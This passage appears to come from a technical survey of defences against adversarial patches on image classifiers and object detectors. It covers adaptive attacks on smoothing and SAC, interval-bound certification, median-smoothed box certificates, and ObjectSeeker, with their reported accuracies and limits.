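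Smoothing kept 78% accuracy and watermarking 56% against an attacker who ignored the defence and used a patch covering 2% of the image. Chiang, Ni and colleagues then included the cleaning step in the attack's gradient computation. Accuracy fell to 14% with smoothing and 13% with watermarking, even though the attacker could place the patch only in a corner.

Watermarking could also do harm when an image had no patch, because it removed part of the object instead. In one CIFAR-10 test, the classifier was more accurate on attacked images (59.3%) than on clean ones (45.3%).

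*Segment and Complete* (SAC, 2021), which Liu, Levine and colleagues presented at CVPR in 2022, locates the patch in two stages before the ordinary detector runs. First, an adversarially trained segmentation network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. A second step then fills in the marked shape, so that a few missed pixels do not leave part of the patch behind.

The second step guarantees that the completed shape covers the entire patch if the number of wrongly marked pixels is below a set limit. However, the guarantee does not ensure that the segmentation network's errors stay below that limit, and the attacker can target that network too.

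Liu, Levine and colleagues reported that their defence, SAC, gave strong results under adaptive attacks with no loss on clean images. When Li, Zhu and colleagues recomputed Thys and colleagues' patch against the released SAC model, AP was 57.1, compared with 37.3 without a defence, and clean AP stayed at 96.2. Jedi, which detects high-entropy areas, raised AP under attack to 64.4 but lowered clean AP to 92.3. Local gradient smoothing made the detector easier to fool, lowering AP under attack to 24.1.

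SAC scored 0.3 against the repeating texture and 0.6 against the camouflage, and Jedi scored 2.3 and 0.7. This is unsurprising, because these methods are designed to find a limited foreign region, while adversarial clothes cover most of the person. Even if a segmentation network marked the clothes perfectly, removing them would leave the detector with little more than a head and hands.

*AdROD* (2026), a study of defences for self-driving cars, found a similar weakness with traffic lights. SAC worked well against a square of noise but less well against several other shapes and textures. Adversarial training was also less effective when the test attack differed from the training attack, and the drop was largest for a version trained on people. AdROD combines several models, and its second version uses changes between video frames to locate the patch.

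### A guarantee for small patches

After breaking the existing defences, Chiang, Ni and colleagues looked for one that could be proven to work. Their method certifies that no square patch of a given size, whatever its position or colours, can change a classifier's prediction for a particular image. They presented it as the first certified defence against patches.

The proof uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel under the patch has the interval from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its exact value. For a layer with weights W and biases b, an interval with centre c and half-width r becomes:

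new centre = Wc + b

new half-width = |W|r

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. For example, a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ on the inputs 0.5 and 0.3 normally gives 0.7. If a patch covers only the first input, the new centre is 0.7 and the new half-width is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the output lies between −0.3 and 1.7. Because this range includes negative values, a classifier that relied on a positive output would get no certificate.

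At the last layer, an image is certified if the correct class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest possible score. The procedure has to repeat this for each position of the patch, which means 784 positions for a 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image. The intervals widen from layer to layer and are usually too loose to certify anything in an ordinary network, so the researchers trained the network to keep them narrow.

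The table gives the best results for each patch size, in percent. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate.

| Dataset | Patch | Share of image | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 × 2 | 0.5% | 98.5 | 91.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 5 × 5 | 3.2% | 92.9 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 | 0.4% | 65.8 | 51.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 47.8 | 30.3 |

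The CIFAR-10 network reaches about 89% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Protecting it against the larger patch therefore lowered clean accuracy by about 41 points, far more than free training did on the same dataset.

A certificate for a square also covers any shape that fits inside the square. The researchers computed new certificates, without retraining, for other shapes with the same number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for 25 pixels was 30.3% for a square and 29.0% for a line. On handwritten digits, it fell from 59.7% for a square to 32.4% for a line.

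Training on every position took 46 to 56 GPU-hours for small CIFAR-10 networks. With ten random positions per image, it took less than an hour, and certified accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points. The researchers used the time saved to train a larger network, which beat the small ones by 8 to 12 points. Training that network on every position would have taken almost 15 days. The researchers still considered the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

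Later certified classifiers used other techniques. *Jujutsu* (2021) mentions PatchGuard, which limits each internal feature to a small part of the image, and PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image in two rounds.

A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable under the specified changes, not that it is correct. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrates this on classifiers certified against small pixel changes. The attack alters an image by more than the certified budget, so that the network misclassifies it and certifies the wrong answer. With a certified budget of 8, these images received certificates more often than natural ones. A certificate therefore does not prove that nobody has tampered with an image.

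### A guarantee for boxes

Chiang, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, extended certification to object detectors. The method treats the detector as a black box and needs no retraining, so it works with existing models such as YOLOv3.

The defense makes 2,000 copies of the image, adds random noise to each, removes most of the noise with a separate network, and runs the detector on all of them. It then places each side of a bounding box at its median position across the copies.

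An average would give a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the image is 640 pixels wide and every noisy copy places the left side of a box at exactly 320. The bound for an average depends on the whole range of possible positions, so it could guarantee only that an attacker cannot move the side outside the range from 48 to 592. The bound for a median depends on how closely the copies agree. For noise with standard deviation σ and an attack of Euclidean length below ε, the median stays between these two percentiles:

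lower = Φ(−ε/σ), upper = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If 85% of the copies place the side between 318 and 322, with the rest split evenly on either side, an attacker can't push the median outside that range. In practice the method uses slightly wider percentiles to allow for the limited number of copies.

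A detector outputs boxes in no fixed order, and their number varies from copy to copy. The method therefore groups the boxes by label and position in a three-by-three grid, and sorts them within each group before taking medians. A box counts as certifiably correct if its label cannot change and even the worst box within the bounds has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box.

The table gives AP on COCO. Certified AP is the lowest value to which any attack within the limit could reduce the smoothed detector.

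| Detector | Original | Smoothed, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

YOLOv3 lost a third of its clean AP, and each image took 2,000 times as much computation. The researchers acknowledged that the certified values are far too low for real applications.

The true robustness within the limit is probably much higher. A 20-step PGD attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 reduced its recall by only 1.1%. But that attack estimated each gradient from just five noisy copies, so a stronger one might do more damage.

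The limit of 0.36 is also very small. Spread evenly over a 640-by-480 colour image, it allows each pixel value to change by about 0.1 on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing a single pixel from black to white is a perturbation of length 1.73, which exceeds the limit, so the certificate does not apply to the Maryland cloak or any other visible pattern.

*LipSSD* (2026) pursues robustness in the detector itself, by constraining how fast its output can change as the input changes.

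### Masking half the picture

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, developed by other researchers, as the first framework with provable guarantees against patches that hide objects from detectors. DetectorGuard adapts a robust image classifier to check the detector's output, and it performs almost as well as an ordinary detector on clean images.

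*ObjectSeeker* (2022) draws many vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides and repeats. Some of the blanked-out areas will cover the whole patch, whatever its shape or colours, so the detector then runs on an image without adversarial pixels.

The same person may appear in many of the masked images, so a second step removes duplicate boxes without giving the attacker a way to remove the real ones. A separate procedure checks whether a given object is certifiably safe from any patch that fits the threat model, including one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

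The guarantee depends on the detector recognising the object from the part left unmasked. A patch on a wall beside a person is easy to mask, but a mask that covers a patch on someone's chest also covers much of the body. In the *AdROD* tests, ObjectSeeker was also less effective when the patch overlapped its target. If a person wore a printed shirt and trousers, masking the whole pattern would leave the detector only the head or the feet to recognise them from.
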